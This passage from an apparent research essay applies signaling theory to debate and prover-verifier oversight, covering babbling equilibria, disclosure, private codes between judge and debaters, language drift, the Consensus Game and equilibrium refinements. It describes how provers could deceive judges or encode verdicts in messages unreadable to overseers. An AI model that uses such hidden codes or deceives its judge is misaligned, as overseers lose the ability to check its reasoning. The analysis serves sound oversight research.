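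The switch happens at 50% only because the judge's loss is the same for both kinds of error. If the loss from accepting a wrong answer is c times the loss from rejecting a right one, the judge accepts a pooled answer only when the prior is at least c/(1 + c). With c = 4 the threshold is 80%, so the judge would reject every answer even when 70% are correct.

The prior probability that an answer is correct also rises as the system proposing the answers improves. If that system's accuracy rises from 50% to 90%, so does the accuracy of a judge that accepts every answer. A developer who tracked only the judge's accuracy might wrongly conclude that the judge was learning from the prover.

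Informative messages don't always help the judge either. Garrido-Merchán works through an example in which 30% of defendants are guilty and a judge convicts when guilt is at least 50% likely. The prosecutor wants convictions and commits in advance to an investigation that flags every guilty defendant and 3/7 of the innocent ones. A flag then makes guilt 50% likely, so the judge convicts 60% of defendants instead of none. Half of those convictions are mistakes, so the judge is right 70% of the time, the same as when acquitting everyone. Without the commitment, the prosecutor would flag every innocent defendant too, and the judge would go back to acquitting everyone.

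### Partial information when interests partly agree

So far, the prover's preferred verdict has not depended on the truth. Cheap talk can carry some information when the sender's preferred action changes with the state. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the standard model of this case. Suppose a judge gives each answer a score a, and the answer's true quality θ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The judge loses (a − θ)², so its preferred score equals the quality. The prover observes θ and loses (a − θ − b)², so its preferred score is above the quality by b, the prover's bias.

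Complete honesty is not an equilibrium for any positive b. If the judge believed every report and b were 0.1, a prover with an answer of quality 0.5 would report 0.6. Crawford and Sobel show that in equilibrium the sender divides the range of qualities into intervals, or cells, and in effect reports only which cell contains θ. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) identifies incorrect statements in the proof that such equilibria exist and repairs the proof, so the theorem still holds.

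Indifference at the boundaries fixes the sizes of the cells. After hearing a cell, the judge gives the score at its midpoint. A prover whose answer lies exactly on a boundary t must be indifferent between the scores on either side, so t + b has to lie halfway between the two midpoints. This requires each cell to be 4b longer than the one below it. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, give the resulting length of the first of N cells:

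ℓ₁ = (1 − 2bN(N − 1)) / N

An equilibrium with N cells exists only if this length is positive, so 2bN(N − 1) must be below 1. With b = 0.1, the left side is 0.4 for two cells and 1.2 for three, so two is the maximum. The first cell runs from 0 to 0.3 and the second from 0.3 to 1, and the judge gives them scores of 0.15 and 0.65. At the boundary, the prover's preferred score is 0.4, which is 0.25 from each of the judge's scores.

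A cell of length ℓ contributes ℓ³/12 to the judge's average loss. With two cells of lengths 0.3 and 0.7, that loss is (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031. Under babbling, the judge always gives 0.5 and its average loss is 1/12, or about 0.083. The prover's average loss is b² higher in each case, so it also falls, from about 0.093 under babbling to 0.041 with two cells. Under somewhat stronger assumptions, Crawford and Sobel prove that before the prover learns the state, both players prefer the equilibrium with the most cells.

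After seeing the answer, the prover may prefer babbling. If the answer's quality is 0.4 and the bias is 0.1, the prover's preferred score is 0.5, which is what babbling gives it. Even in the better equilibrium, all answers with quality between 0.3 and 1 pool, so they get the same score. As the bias b grows, less communication is possible, and at b = 0.25 or above babbling is the only equilibrium. Longer messages would not change these limits, which depend only on how far the players' interests differ.

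Language models don't necessarily start near these equilibria. Hasani Balyani and colleagues had eight models play the sender, told them the state, the bias and the payoff rule, and collected 39,569 messages. They scored informativeness from 0 for babbling to 1 for full revelation. At a bias of 0.12, the most informative equilibrium scores 0.18, but the models averaged 0.82, excluding one that often broke the required format. The models typically announced the state plus their bias, which gained them nothing because a receiver can subtract a constant. Telling them to maximize their own payoff made almost no difference.

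Some models could play more strategically when prompted. When told how many cells the equilibrium had, the reasoning models named a correct cell in 20% to 99% of their messages, while the other models did so in at most 0.5%. The researchers did not train the models on the payoff, so the experiment shows only how the models behave before such training. The researchers also found that a decoder based only on text embeddings, which represent a message's content as a list of numbers, could not recover the stated figures, so the same messages looked almost like babbling. A judge may therefore gain little from informative messages because it cannot decode them.

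### When only correct answers have proofs

Evidence changes the result because a sender with a wrong answer cannot fake it. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, describes a seller of boxes that each hold between 0 and 100 apples. Buyers can count the apples after the sale, so the seller cannot lie, but it can say nothing or make a vague statement. If it says "at least six", buyers should infer exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If it says nothing, they should infer that the box is empty. The seller therefore does best to state the exact number.

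Economists call this process unravelling. The seller with the best product reveals its quality, so buyers now take silence as a sign of a worse product. The next-best seller then has a reason to reveal too, and so on down to the worst.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a general version with a salesman who may withhold data but not misreport it. The buyer purchases more when expected quality is higher, and the salesman wants to sell as much as possible. Whatever data x the salesman has, it could disclose everything. The report r(x) that it actually chooses must therefore leave the buyer's estimate of quality θ at least as high:

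E[θ | x] ≤ E[θ | r(x)]

Averaged over all possible data, both sides equal the prior expectation of θ. If the right side were ever strictly larger, the averages would differ, so the two sides are always equal. The salesman therefore hides nothing that matters to the purchase.

Suppose that in an oversight game only correct answers have proofs, and the judge can check them without error. A judge that reasons about every possible message must accept an answer when it sees a proof, because it knows the answer is correct. If 30% of answers are correct, the judge rejects any answer given without a proof, because at most 30% of those answers are correct, and the share falls with each proof that a prover shows. Every prover with a proof therefore shows it, so the answers given without one are wrong and the judge always decides correctly.

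When an answer has a 70% prior probability of being correct, a judge that gives only yes-or-no verdicts may still accept answers without proofs. If no prover shows a proof, that probability stays at 70%, so the judge accepts every answer. A prover with a proof already wins every time and has no reason to show it. The same holds if provers show proofs for up to 4/7 of the correct answers, because at least half of the answers without proofs are still correct. There is also an equilibrium in which every correct answer comes with a proof and the judge rejects answers without one.

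Milgrom's theorem doesn't rule out the equilibrium with silence because it assumes a buyer who responds to every improvement in their estimate, and a yes-or-no judge responds only when its belief crosses a threshold. A graded reward restores the incentive to give a proof. In Anil and colleagues' game, the prover earns more as the verifier's probability of "yes" rises, so it would gain from raising that probability from 70% to 100%. As long as the prover sometimes stays silent when its answer is wrong, a proof earns strictly more than silence, whatever the prior.

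Some correct answers may have no proof that the prover can find. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* considers sellers whose tests are sometimes inconclusive. A seller who knows that the product is bad stays silent, and buyers cannot tell this seller from one with nothing to report, so some information stays hidden in equilibrium. In the 70% example with yes-or-no verdicts, if fewer than 4/7 of the correct answers have proofs, the judge accepts answers without proofs even when the prover shows every proof it has. The judge therefore accepts every answer and is right 70% of the time, as under babbling.

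The judge also has to understand the evidence. Grossman notes that a doctor might need to teach a patient four years of medicine to explain a contribution to ulcer research. The doctor could easily claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, but that claim is hard to verify. Milgrom analyzes a buyer who can take in only k pieces of data. In one equilibrium, the salesman reports the k most favorable pieces, and the buyer assumes that none of the rest is better than the worst one reported. The selection doesn't fool the buyer, but the buyer still doesn't learn the details of the omitted pieces.

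### Messages that the judge never sees

Babbling is still a Nash equilibrium in the game with proofs. Suppose 30% of answers are correct, the prover never shows a proof, and the judge rejects every answer, even one with a proof. The judge earns 0.7 and would earn no more by planning to accept proofs, because the prover never shows any. The prover earns 0 whether or not it shows a proof. Milgrom describes the same equilibrium in his sales game and calls it unnatural, because a buyer has no good reason to ignore precise information.

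His remedy is sequential equilibrium, one of several refinements that constrain behavior after messages nobody sends. It requires the buyer's decision to be a best reply to every possible report, whereas Nash equilibrium requires this only for the reports that the salesman actually makes. A judge that would reject a valid proof violates the sequential condition but satisfies the Nash condition if no prover ever sends such a proof.

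Grossman's buyers meet the stronger condition by reasoning alone. They have no earlier experience with the seller and infer what it must be hiding by considering what it could have said. A judge trained by reinforcement learning instead adjusts its behavior after receiving messages, and its reward does not depend on how it would have answered a message that was never sent.

The effect appears in the gradients that training follows. In the 30% example, let x be the probability that a prover with a correct answer shows its proof, and y the probability that the judge accepts a proof. If the judge rejects silence, the average payoffs are

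prover: 0.3xy

judge: 0.7 + 0.3xy

The judge's payoff changes with y at the rate 0.3x, and the prover's payoff changes with x at the rate 0.3y. When x is 0, the judge has no incentive to learn to accept proofs, and when y is 0, the prover has no incentive to show them. Both would gain if x and y rose together, but when x and y are both 0, both gradients are 0. Whether small random variations are enough to start that increase depends on the learning dynamics.

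When proofs are rare, the judge still gets little feedback about them. If one question in 10,000 comes with a proof, about 90% of training batches of 1,000 questions contain no proofs.

With a 70% prior, the prover may have a reason to stop showing proofs. Suppose the judge accepts every answer given without a proof but accepts only 95% of answers given with one, perhaps because it sometimes misreads proofs. A prover with a correct answer then wins more often by leaving the proof out. Training makes proofs rarer, so the judge has fewer chances to correct its mistakes.

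A neural network can still respond sensibly to messages that never appear in this training. A language model has been trained on many proofs before it becomes a judge, and updates from one kind of message can change its response to another. It may therefore accept a valid proof the first time a prover sends one. But the judge has not been rewarded or penalized for that response in the oversight game, and training on other messages may have made the response worse. A developer can train the response directly by adding proofs to the judge's training data. These should include invalid proofs, since a judge trained only on valid ones could learn to accept anything that looks like a proof.

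## Arbitrary conventions and language drift between judge and debaters

A judge that does learn from messages may learn a code that nobody else can read. The passport game had two equally good codes, the plain one and the reverse one, and larger vocabularies allow far more codes.

### Counting the codes

Consider a cheap-talk game with K messages. Let σ(m | ω) be the probability that the sender sends message m in state ω, and ρ(a | m) the probability that the receiver responds to m with action a. A player's expected payoff is

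U = Σ μ(ω) σ(m | ω) ρ(a | m) u(ω, a)

where the sum runs over all states, messages and actions. Sobel's result that relabeling an equilibrium gives another one follows from this formula. Let π be a permutation of the messages. The sender now sends π(m) wherever it used to send m, and the receiver treats π(m) as it used to treat m. The sum contains the same terms in a different order, so U stays the same. Every deviation from the new strategies also matches a deviation from the old ones with the same payoff, so neither player gains by deviating.

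K messages have K! = K × (K − 1) × … × 1 permutations. If each message has its own distinct use, every permutation gives a different code, so permuting the messages of one informative equilibrium gives K! equilibria. Five messages give 120 codes and ten give 3,628,800. If the sender needs only n of the K messages, there are K!/(K − n)! codes. A vocabulary of 20,000 words, with one word for each of two verdicts, gives about 400 million codes.

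Each player earns the same reward in all of these equilibria, so a reward that depends only on the question and the verdict cannot favor the code in which words keep their ordinary meaning. To favor that code, a designer needs a reward that depends on the words themselves, a player that doesn't adapt, or a suitable starting point.

A private code also requires a sender with a reason to inform the judge. If an advocate is rewarded for acceptance whether or not the claim is true, and the judge can't check its messages, no equilibrium is informative, so there is nothing to relabel. Codes can form when the sender's reward rises with the judge's accuracy, as a helpful prover's does, or when messages point to evidence. Evidence limits which claims a sender can get accepted, but not how it encodes them. In the game with the blue plus sign, for example, the prover could send the two coordinates in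 swapped order, and a verifier trained alongside it would learn to swap them back.

A code can also convey a verdict without the reasons for it. Suppose a helpful prover ends every correct solution with a semicolon. The judge can then score perfectly without reading the solutions, and a dishonest prover can fool it by ending an incorrect solution with a semicolon. This fits Anil and colleagues' finding that verifiers trained with fully cooperative provers are easy to deceive.

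### Labels hidden in explanations

Researchers found this problem in cooperative rationalization, a method for explaining text classifiers that Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola introduced in 2016. A selector picks a few words from a text, and a predictor guesses the text's label from those words alone. Training rewards both for correct predictions, and the selected words serve as the explanation.

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) describes how a selector and a predictor can fail by relying on an arbitrary code. The selector could pick the first word of every negative text and the last word of every positive one. The predictor could then infer the label from the word's position, and the explanation would be short and sufficient for a correct prediction, but worthless. The selector could just as well pick a period for positive texts and a comma for negative ones.

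The paper tests this on short passages about the appearance of beers, labeled positive or negative. Each selector could pick about eight words. The researchers also trained a separate predictor on the words the selector left out. One selector was "label-aware", meaning that it first predicted the label from the full text and then used that prediction to choose words. A predictor that read the full text was right 87.1% of the time.

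| Selector | Accuracy from selected words | Accuracy from the remaining words |
|---|---|---|
| Random words | 74.3% | 83.1% |
| Original method | 81.4% | 74.6% |
| Label-aware | 87.0% | 85.8% |
| Label-aware, with an opponent | 85.3% | 73.6% |

The label-aware selector helped the predictor most, but its selections were the poorest explanations. The text it left unselected was more informative than the text left after a random selection, so it had mostly left out the evidence. From one negative review it picked ". looks", "no" and "no", and left out "pretty gross". On longer reviews where people had marked the relevant passages, 68% of the words it selected were relevant, compared with 86% for the original method, although predictions from its selections were more accurate.

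The original method also seemed to form a code in one experiment. It tended to select color words such as "dark-brown" and "yellow", and the paper suggests that the players had divided the colors into positive and negative ones. The evidence is indirect, since a reviewer could really be complaining that a beer is a washed-out yellow.

The opponent in the last row of the table is a third player that predicts the label from the words the selector leaves out. Training penalizes the selector unless this player does worse than the main predictor by a set margin. This breaks the symmetry between codes, because the third player isn't part of the code and can use any evidence left behind. With the opponent, the share of relevant words rose from 68% to 86%. The penalty doesn't rule out codes, though, since a selector could include all the evidence and still add a comma to mark the label.

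Two players can also get stuck on a poor clue that they did not invent. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) call this interlocking in *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization*. In their example, a text has two sentences, and the first is more informative. Both players receive the payoff in the table.

| | Predictor has learned sentence 1 | Predictor has learned sentence 2 |
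|---|---|---|
| Selector picks sentence 1 | −1 | −10 |
| Selector picks sentence 2 | −20 | −2 |

It is an equilibrium for the selector to pick sentence 2 and the predictor to learn from it, although both would prefer sentence 1. Changing the selector's policy gradually doesn't help either. Let p be the probability that the selector picks sentence 1. For each of the two versions of the predictor, the average loss is a straight line in p. A predictor that adapts to the selector always gets the lower of the two lines, which rises from 2 at p = 0 to 7.3 at p = 2/3 and then falls to 1 at p = 1. A selector that starts at p = 0 has to get past this peak to reach p = 1. Yu and colleagues prove more generally that the loss is concave in the selector's policy, so it can have many local minima at the extremes.

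One experiment added a comma or a period to the start of each beer review. The task was to judge the beer's aroma, which the first sentence almost never discussed. When the mark matched the label 80% of the time, the original method still selected the first sentence in 99.9% of reviews. When the mark matched only 70% of the time, the method selected that sentence in 12.6% of reviews. Accuracy was 83.3% in the first case and 84.7% in the second, so a developer who watched only accuracy would hardly have noticed the change.

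A modified method gives the selector feedback from a second predictor that reads all the sentences with different weights. It reduced the 99.9% to 29.8%. In a harder test, the task was to judge how the beer felt in the mouth, and the researchers first trained the predictor for 20 rounds on first sentences alone. The modified method still selected the first sentence in 97% of reviews.

### English that stops meaning English

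The selectors in these experiments could only choose existing words. A sender that writes its own messages can also change what words mean, even if it starts out fluent in English. Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) measured this in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* with two translation models, one that translated French into English and another that translated that English into German. They trained each model on its own task first, then both together on image captions. The first model's reward was the log-probability that the second assigned to the correct German sentence, and nothing rewarded good English.

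BLEU scores each translation from 0 to 100 by its word overlap with a reference translation. The English score measures how far the messages drifted, and the German score measures how well the pair communicated.

| Training | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| Before joint training | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Only the second model trained | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both trained, no constraint | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Both trained, reward for fluent English | 21.63 | 26.88 |
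| Both trained, rewards for fluency and for matching the image | 23.65 | 27.87 |

Without a constraint, the English score fell by more than half while the German score rose by eight points. The messages also grew very long and repeated the same tokens, so the researchers had to cap their length. But drift contributed little to the German improvement, because about three-quarters of it appeared when only the second model was trained and the messages could not drift. Both constraints improved the German score as well as the English one. Lee and colleagues suggest that the constraints helped by narrowing the range of languages the two models had to search.

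Fluency and meaning need separate constraints. The fluency reward comes from a language model that scores how likely a sentence is in English, regardless of what it refers to. As Lee and colleagues illustrate, a pair of agents could use "democracy is a political system" to mean two elephants and a lion. The image reward limits this because it depends on how well the English message matches the picture that the French caption describes. With a fluency model trained on captions instead of encyclopedia text, the two rewards together brought the English score to 26.24, close to where it started.

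An overseer often has no equivalent of the picture, which independently confirms what a message ought to say. An overseer with such a source would need the debaters less. The translation models were also small recurrent networks from 2019. Today's language models start with much better English, so drift may take longer. But relabeling is possible for players of any size, and a reward based on the verdict gives a large model no more reason to preserve meaning than it gives a small one.

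### The Consensus Game

A more direct way to preserve meaning is to penalize players for moving away from a pretrained language model. *The Consensus Game* (Jacob, Shen and colleagues, 2023) studied this in a game that leaves the model unchanged. The game was designed to reconcile two ways of getting an answer from a language model that often disagree. A user can ask for the answer directly, or ask the model whether a candidate answer is correct.

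In the game, a question x comes with a fixed list of candidate answers. Chance picks v, either "correct" or "incorrect", with equal probability. A generator sees v and names a candidate y. A discriminator sees y but not v, and guesses v. Both players earn 1 if the guess is right and 0 otherwise. If π_G and π_D are their strategies, each player's expected payoff is

½ Σ π_G(y | v) π_D(v | y)

where the sum runs over both values of v and all candidates y.

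The true answer does not appear in this formula. Suppose the question is where Barack Obama was born. If the generator says "Nairobi" to signal "correct" and "Honolulu" to signal "incorrect", and the discriminator reads the names that way, both earn 1 every time. This is an equilibrium with the same payoff as the truthful one.

Jacob and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty from each player's payoff. For the generator it is λ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between its current strategy π_G and its initial strategy π_G¹:

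D(π_G, π_G¹) = Σ π_G(y | v) log [π_G(y | v) / π_G¹(y | v)]

The divergence is 0 when the two strategies agree and grows as they separate. The discriminator pays a similar penalty.

The initial strategies come from the language model. The generator's is based on how likely the model is to produce a candidate after the prompt "Answer:" compared with after "Incorrect Answer:". The discriminator's comes from asking the model whether each candidate is correct and normalizing the results across candidates.

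The players then adjust to each other over many rounds. After round t, the generator computes an average of the discriminator's past behavior and updates its strategy:

Q_G(y | v) = (1/2t) × the sum of π_D(v | y) over rounds 1 to t

π_G(y | v) ∝ exp { [Q_G(y | v) + λ log π_G¹(y | v)] / [1/(ηt) + λ] }

The symbol ∝ means the right-hand side is rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1, and η is a learning rate. The discriminator's update has the same form with the roles swapped. As t grows, the term 1/(ηt) vanishes, and the generator's strategy approaches its initial strategy multiplied by exp(Q_G/λ). The generator thus favors candidates that the discriminator classifies as intended, weighted by their initial probability under the language model. The researchers set λ and η to 0.1 for both players and ran 5,000 rounds per question, which takes about a fifth of a second.

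The table gives the percentage of correct answers on multiple-choice benchmarks for two LLaMA models, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. MMLU and ARC test knowledge, RACE tests reading comprehension, and HHH tests whether a model prefers helpful, honest and harmless replies.

| Benchmark and model | Asking directly | Initial generator | Initial discriminator | Discriminator after the game |
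|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, 7B | 30.4 | 30.5 | 40.4 | 39.9 |
| MMLU, 13B | 41.7 | 41.7 | 41.9 | 45.1 |
| ARC Easy, 7B | 68.2 | 69.5 | 52.5 | 71.5 |
| ARC Easy, 13B | 71.2 | 73.0 | 65.0 | 76.4 |
| ARC Challenge, 7B | 47.3 | 56.5 | 42.7 | 58.3 |
| ARC Challenge, 13B | 51.9 | 59.3 | 48.5 | 61.4 |
| RACE Middle, 7B | 57.7 | 60.4 | 51.5 | 63.5 |
| RACE Middle, 13B | 60.1 | 64.8 | 58.3 | 68.6 |
| RACE High, 7B | 46.4 | 53.1 | 46.0 | 56.4 |
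| RACE High, 13B | 47.9 | 58.9 | 55.1 | 62.8 |
| HHH, 7B | 59.3 | 67.4 | 70.1 | 71.5 |
| HHH, 13B | 60.2 | 57.9 | 69.2 | 61.1 |

The game beat both initial strategies in ten of the twelve rows, by 1.4 to 3.9 points over the better one. The improvement over asking directly was often much larger, but some of it came from the initial strategies. On ARC Challenge, the smaller model's accuracy rose by 11 points, nine of which came from the initial generator. Its final accuracy of 58.3% exceeded the 56.0% and 53.0% reported for the much larger LLaMA-65B and PaLM-540B. The gains were slight when models wrote their own answers to math problems. The larger model scored 23.0%, compared with 22.5% for a majority vote among its answers.

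### What an anchor keeps

The penalty makes the Nairobi code less attractive but doesn't always remove it. Suppose Honolulu and Nairobi are the only candidates, and the language model initially favors the ordinary meaning with probability 0.8 in both roles. Let g be the probability that the generator names Honolulu when it should give the correct answer. In equilibrium, the discriminator reads Honolulu as correct with the same probability, and g satisfies

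log [g / (1 − g)] = log (0.8 / 0.2) + (2g − 1) / 2λ

With λ = 0.1, this equation has three solutions, at about 0.998, 0.253 and 0.038. At 0.038, the players use the Nairobi code about 96% of the time, and neither gains by switching alone, even though both penalties apply. The update rule reaches 0.998 because it starts at 0.8, above the middle solution. Only the truthful equilibrium would remain if λ were above about 0.113, or if the initial probability were above about 86%.

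The formal guarantee is weaker than the result of this calculation. Jacob and colleagues cite a theorem that each player's average strategy stays within a divergence of roughly 1/λ from its initial strategy, which is 10 when λ is 0.1. In the example, a generator that always named Nairobi as the correct answer would diverge by only log(1/0.2), or about 1.6, so the theorem does not rule it out.

An anchor also preserves the starting model's mistakes. If the model initially assigns Nairobi a probability of 0.8, the same calculation raises it to 0.998 for both players. The players still use "correct" in its ordinary sense, but they are now nearly certain of a false answer. Their agreement adds no evidence for that answer, because both strategies come from the same model.

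The last row of the benchmark table shows this problem. The initial discriminator was right 69.2% of the time and the initial generator 57.9%, and with equal penalties the game ended at 61.1% accuracy. When the researchers set λ to 0.01 for the generator and 1.0 for the discriminator, so that the discriminator barely moved, accuracy rose to 70.6%. But a developer needs to know which player is more reliable to choose such weights, and that is hard to find out on questions nobody can grade.

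In *Truth or Deceit?*, Zhang, Zang and Kainz (2024) count the equilibria of a related game. A generator and a verifier each rank n candidate answers from most to least likely to be correct. Both earn 1 if their rankings are identical and 0 otherwise. Any shared ranking is an equilibrium, since a player who changes its ranking alone drops from 1 to 0. Two different rankings are not an equilibrium, since either player can gain by copying the other. The game therefore has n! equilibria without randomization, one for each possible ranking. With four candidates there are 24, including one in which both players rank the answers from worst to best.

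Zhang and colleagues add a penalty for the largest gap between the two players' confidence in any candidate, but two players who agree exactly on a false ranking incur no penalty. The penalty therefore leaves the symmetry intact, and the initial strategies have to determine which equilibrium the players reach. Their main update rule also keeps each player close to its strategy from the previous round, whereas Jacob and colleagues keep it close to its initial strategy. Staying close to the previous round's strategy can slow drift, but it doesn't limit how far a player drifts over many rounds.

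In both games, the players adjust a small table of probabilities for one question, then start the next question from the same language model, which is never trained. In an oversight game, updates accumulate in the model's weights over many thousands of questions. A developer can still penalize divergence from the starting model, but has to set one penalty strength for everything the model writes. A penalty strong enough to keep the word "correct" from changing its meaning may also prevent a debater from learning a better argument.

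### Resets, frozen players and unfamiliar partners

Some remedies limit how long a pair can develop a code. Seeded iterated learning, which Lu and colleagues proposed in 2020, starts with a pretrained student model as the seed. A copy of it, the teacher, trains on the task for a limited time. The student then learns to imitate the teacher's messages, and the next teacher starts as a copy of that student. The method aims to filter out irregular habits through imitation while preserving regular language. It should work better against garbled English than against a code that swaps the meanings of "go" and "stay", which is as regular as ordinary English and as easy to imitate.

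*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* resets more drastically by returning to base models in every round, which gives a code less time to develop. But the verifier can pick the code up again if it trains on messages from writers that already use it.

Freezing the judge prevents relabeling. If the traveler always follows the word, the plain code is the only best choice for a sender who wants her to decide correctly. But the sender still adapts to the judge, including its mistakes. If a frozen network treats some odd phrase as proof, the debaters will learn to use that phrase in training. Freezing also prevents useful learning. In the translation experiment, the researchers froze the sender instead, which kept its English intact but left the German score 5.5 points below the best result in the table.

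A developer can also test for a private code after training. They train several pairs independently, freeze them, and match each sender with a judge from another pair. Suppose there are K equally likely states with one message each, and every pair has settled on one of the K! codes at random. A message then means the same thing to a sender and a judge from different pairs with probability 1/K, so accuracy falls from 100% within pairs to 1/K between them, which is no better than guessing.

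*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) found a large drop of this kind in simulated markets where two sellers repeatedly set prices. Each seller was a simple learning program that chose one of 15 prices based on both sellers' last prices. The researchers trained 1,024 pairs and measured coordination with an index that is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price. The index averaged 0.669 within the original pairs, but fell to 0.134 when the researchers froze the programs and matched them at random with partners from other pairs.

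Different prices alone do not explain the low index, because it was just as low, at 0.138, in matches between programs whose original pairs had reached the same price. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso describe the coordination as "a convention a pair keeps" rather than a strategy that either seller has. They stress that the programs must stop learning before the test. In an earlier experiment by Calvano and colleagues, rematched programs that kept learning partly restored their high profits after tens of thousands of further rounds.

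Prices affect profits directly, so they are not cheap talk. The programs were also lookup tables with hardly any training outside the situations their own partner produced, so part of the drop could come from unfamiliar situations rather than clashing conventions. A judge that fails with an unfamiliar debater could be failing for the same reason. Adding a reader who took no part in the training and interprets messages literally helps. If that reader does much worse than guessing, the words' meanings have probably been reversed, and if it does about as well, the messages may be unreadable or uninformative.

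Rematching also fails to detect any code that all pairs share. In the beer reviews with added punctuation, separately trained pairs would probably all learn that a comma suggests a positive review, so swapping partners would not reduce their accuracy. Debaters that start from the same language model may also drift in the same direction. Training each judge with many different debaters forces the group to use a common code, but all K! common codes give the same reward. Ordinary language therefore has an advantage only if it stands out to the players from the start or if some partners, such as people or frozen models, already use it and do not adapt.

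## What refinements from signaling theory rule out

Economists usually deal with multiple equilibria by adding a refinement, a condition that discards some equilibria as implausible. Sequential equilibrium, for example, rules out a judge that would reject a valid proof, but it lets the judge believe anything about an unexpected message that proves nothing. The judge may believe that only a prover with a wrong answer would send such a message, and then no prover has a reason to send one. Stricter refinements limit what the judge may believe after an unexpected message.

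We can compare them in the game with one prover and a yes-or-no judge. Suppose again that 30% of answers are right and that the judge earns 1 for a correct verdict. With shared interests, the prover also earns 1 for a correct verdict. With conflicting interests, it earns 1 whenever the judge accepts. In the babbling equilibrium of either version, the prover stays silent and the judge rejects every answer. The judge would also reject an answer that came with the claim "my answer is right", but the prover never makes that claim.

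### Who would send an unexpected message?

The best-known refinement is the intuitive criterion, from the work of Cho and Kreps (1987), in *Signaling Games and Stable Equilibria*. It depends on what each type of prover could gain, where a prover's type is whether its answer is right or wrong. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 3*, gives a formal definition that amounts to two steps:

1. Take an unsent message and find the most that each type could earn by sending it, if the judge's reply is a best reply to some belief. If a type would earn less than in equilibrium even then, the judge must give that type zero probability after the message.
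2. The equilibrium fails if some type would still gain from the message under the worst reply that the remaining beliefs allow.

Wolitzky describes the idea as an implicit speech in which the sender tells the receiver to believe that it is one of the types that could gain from sending the message, because no other type would have a reason to send it.

Babbling passes this test in both versions of the game. With shared interests, a prover with a wrong answer wants the judge to reject the answer. If this prover claimed to be right and the judge still rejected the answer, the prover would earn 1, the same as in equilibrium. The first step therefore doesn't exclude this type, and the judge may still believe that the claim comes from a prover with a wrong answer. With conflicting interests, both types could raise their payoff from 0 to 1 by making the claim, so the judge can't exclude either.

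Jeffrey Banks and Joel Sobel proposed stricter conditions in 1987. One, known as D1, compares the types. Let p be the probability that the judge accepts after the unexpected message. If every p that makes one type willing to send the message would make another type strictly better off, the judge must give the first type zero probability. Their weaker condition, divinity, only stops the judge from raising that type's probability above the prior.

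Babbling also passes D1, because D1 excludes neither type of prover. With shared interests, a prover with a wrong answer is willing to claim the answer is right only when p is 0, and a prover with a right answer doesn't gain when p is 0. With conflicting interests, the two types gain at exactly the same values of p.

Refinements that restrict beliefs after unexpected messages can't rule out any equilibrium outcome in a cheap-talk game, where messages don't directly affect payoffs. *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria* (Chen, Kartik and Sobel, 2008) points out that any such outcome can arise from strategies that use every message. For example, a babbling prover can pick its messages at random. No message is then unexpected, so the restriction never applies.

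### When false claims cost more

These tests become useful when sending a message reduces the prover's payoff more if the prover's answer is wrong. Suppose the prover gains from acceptance, and claiming "my answer is right" reduces its payoff by c only if the answer is wrong.

If c is 1.2, a prover with a wrong answer loses by making the claim even if the judge accepts. Under the intuitive criterion, the judge must therefore attribute the claim to a prover with a right answer and accept it. That prover then has a reason to make the claim, so the criterion rules out babbling.

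If c is 0.5, a prover could still earn up to 0.5 from a false claim, so the intuitive criterion excludes neither type of prover. D1 rules out babbling. A prover with a wrong answer is willing to make the claim only if p is at least 0.5, whereas a prover with a right answer gains from any p above 0, so under D1 the judge must believe the claim. Babbling passes divinity, because the judge can keep its prior of 70% that the answer is wrong, which is enough for it to keep rejecting.

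Removing the babbling equilibrium does not necessarily help the judge. When c is below 1, complete honesty is not an equilibrium, because lying would be profitable if the judge believed every claim. In the equilibrium that remains, every prover with a right answer and 3/7 of those with wrong answers make the claim, so a claim is true half the time. The judge accepts it with probability c, which makes a prover with a wrong answer indifferent between lying and silence.

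| Cost of a false claim | Wrong provers who claim to be right | Claims the judge accepts | Payoff of a right prover | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 43% | 20% | 0.2 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 43% | 50% | 0.5 | 70% |
| 0.9 | 43% | 90% | 0.9 | 70% |
| 1.2 | 0% | 100% | 1 | 100% |

A penalty for lying that is smaller than the value of acceptance makes messages informative and helps provers with right answers, but the judge is still right 70% of the time, the same as under babbling.

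Many people seem to bear some cost when they lie. *Justified Communication Equilibrium* (Clark and Fudenberg, 2021) cites a large experimental literature in which a sizable share of subjects tell the truth even when lying would pay more. An AI prover has a lying cost only if its training creates one. If spot checks catch 5% of false claims, the penalty for each one caught must be more than 20 times the reward for acceptance to deter lying. A penalty for moving away from an honest starting model also acts as a lying cost, but it may be too small. If the starting model makes a certain false claim 1% of the time and the penalty weight is 0.1, the penalty for always making that claim is 0.1 × log 100, or about 0.46.

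Lying costs don't fix the meanings of words either. According to *Meaningful Talk*, a game with such costs can still have infinitely many informative equilibria. In the version with shared interests, suppose any false statement costs the prover 0.5. If the prover and judge both use "right" to mean wrong and "wrong" to mean right, the prover's payoff falls from 1 to 0.5. But if the prover alone switched to telling the truth, the judge would misread it and the prover would earn nothing. The swapped meanings therefore remain an equilibrium as long as a lie costs less than 1.

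The length of an argument can also reduce the prover's payoff. Suppose 70% of answers are right and the prover earns the probability that the judge assigns to its answer. Each step of an argument lowers that payoff by 0.02 if the answer is right and by 0.06 if it is wrong, because false steps are harder to construct. If every prover stays silent, each earns 0.7. A prover with a wrong answer would never write six steps, since it could earn at most 1 − 0.36 = 0.64. The intuitive criterion therefore requires the judge to believe that a six-step argument comes from a prover with a right answer. Such a prover could earn 0.88 by writing one, so the equilibrium in which every prover stays silent fails the criterion.

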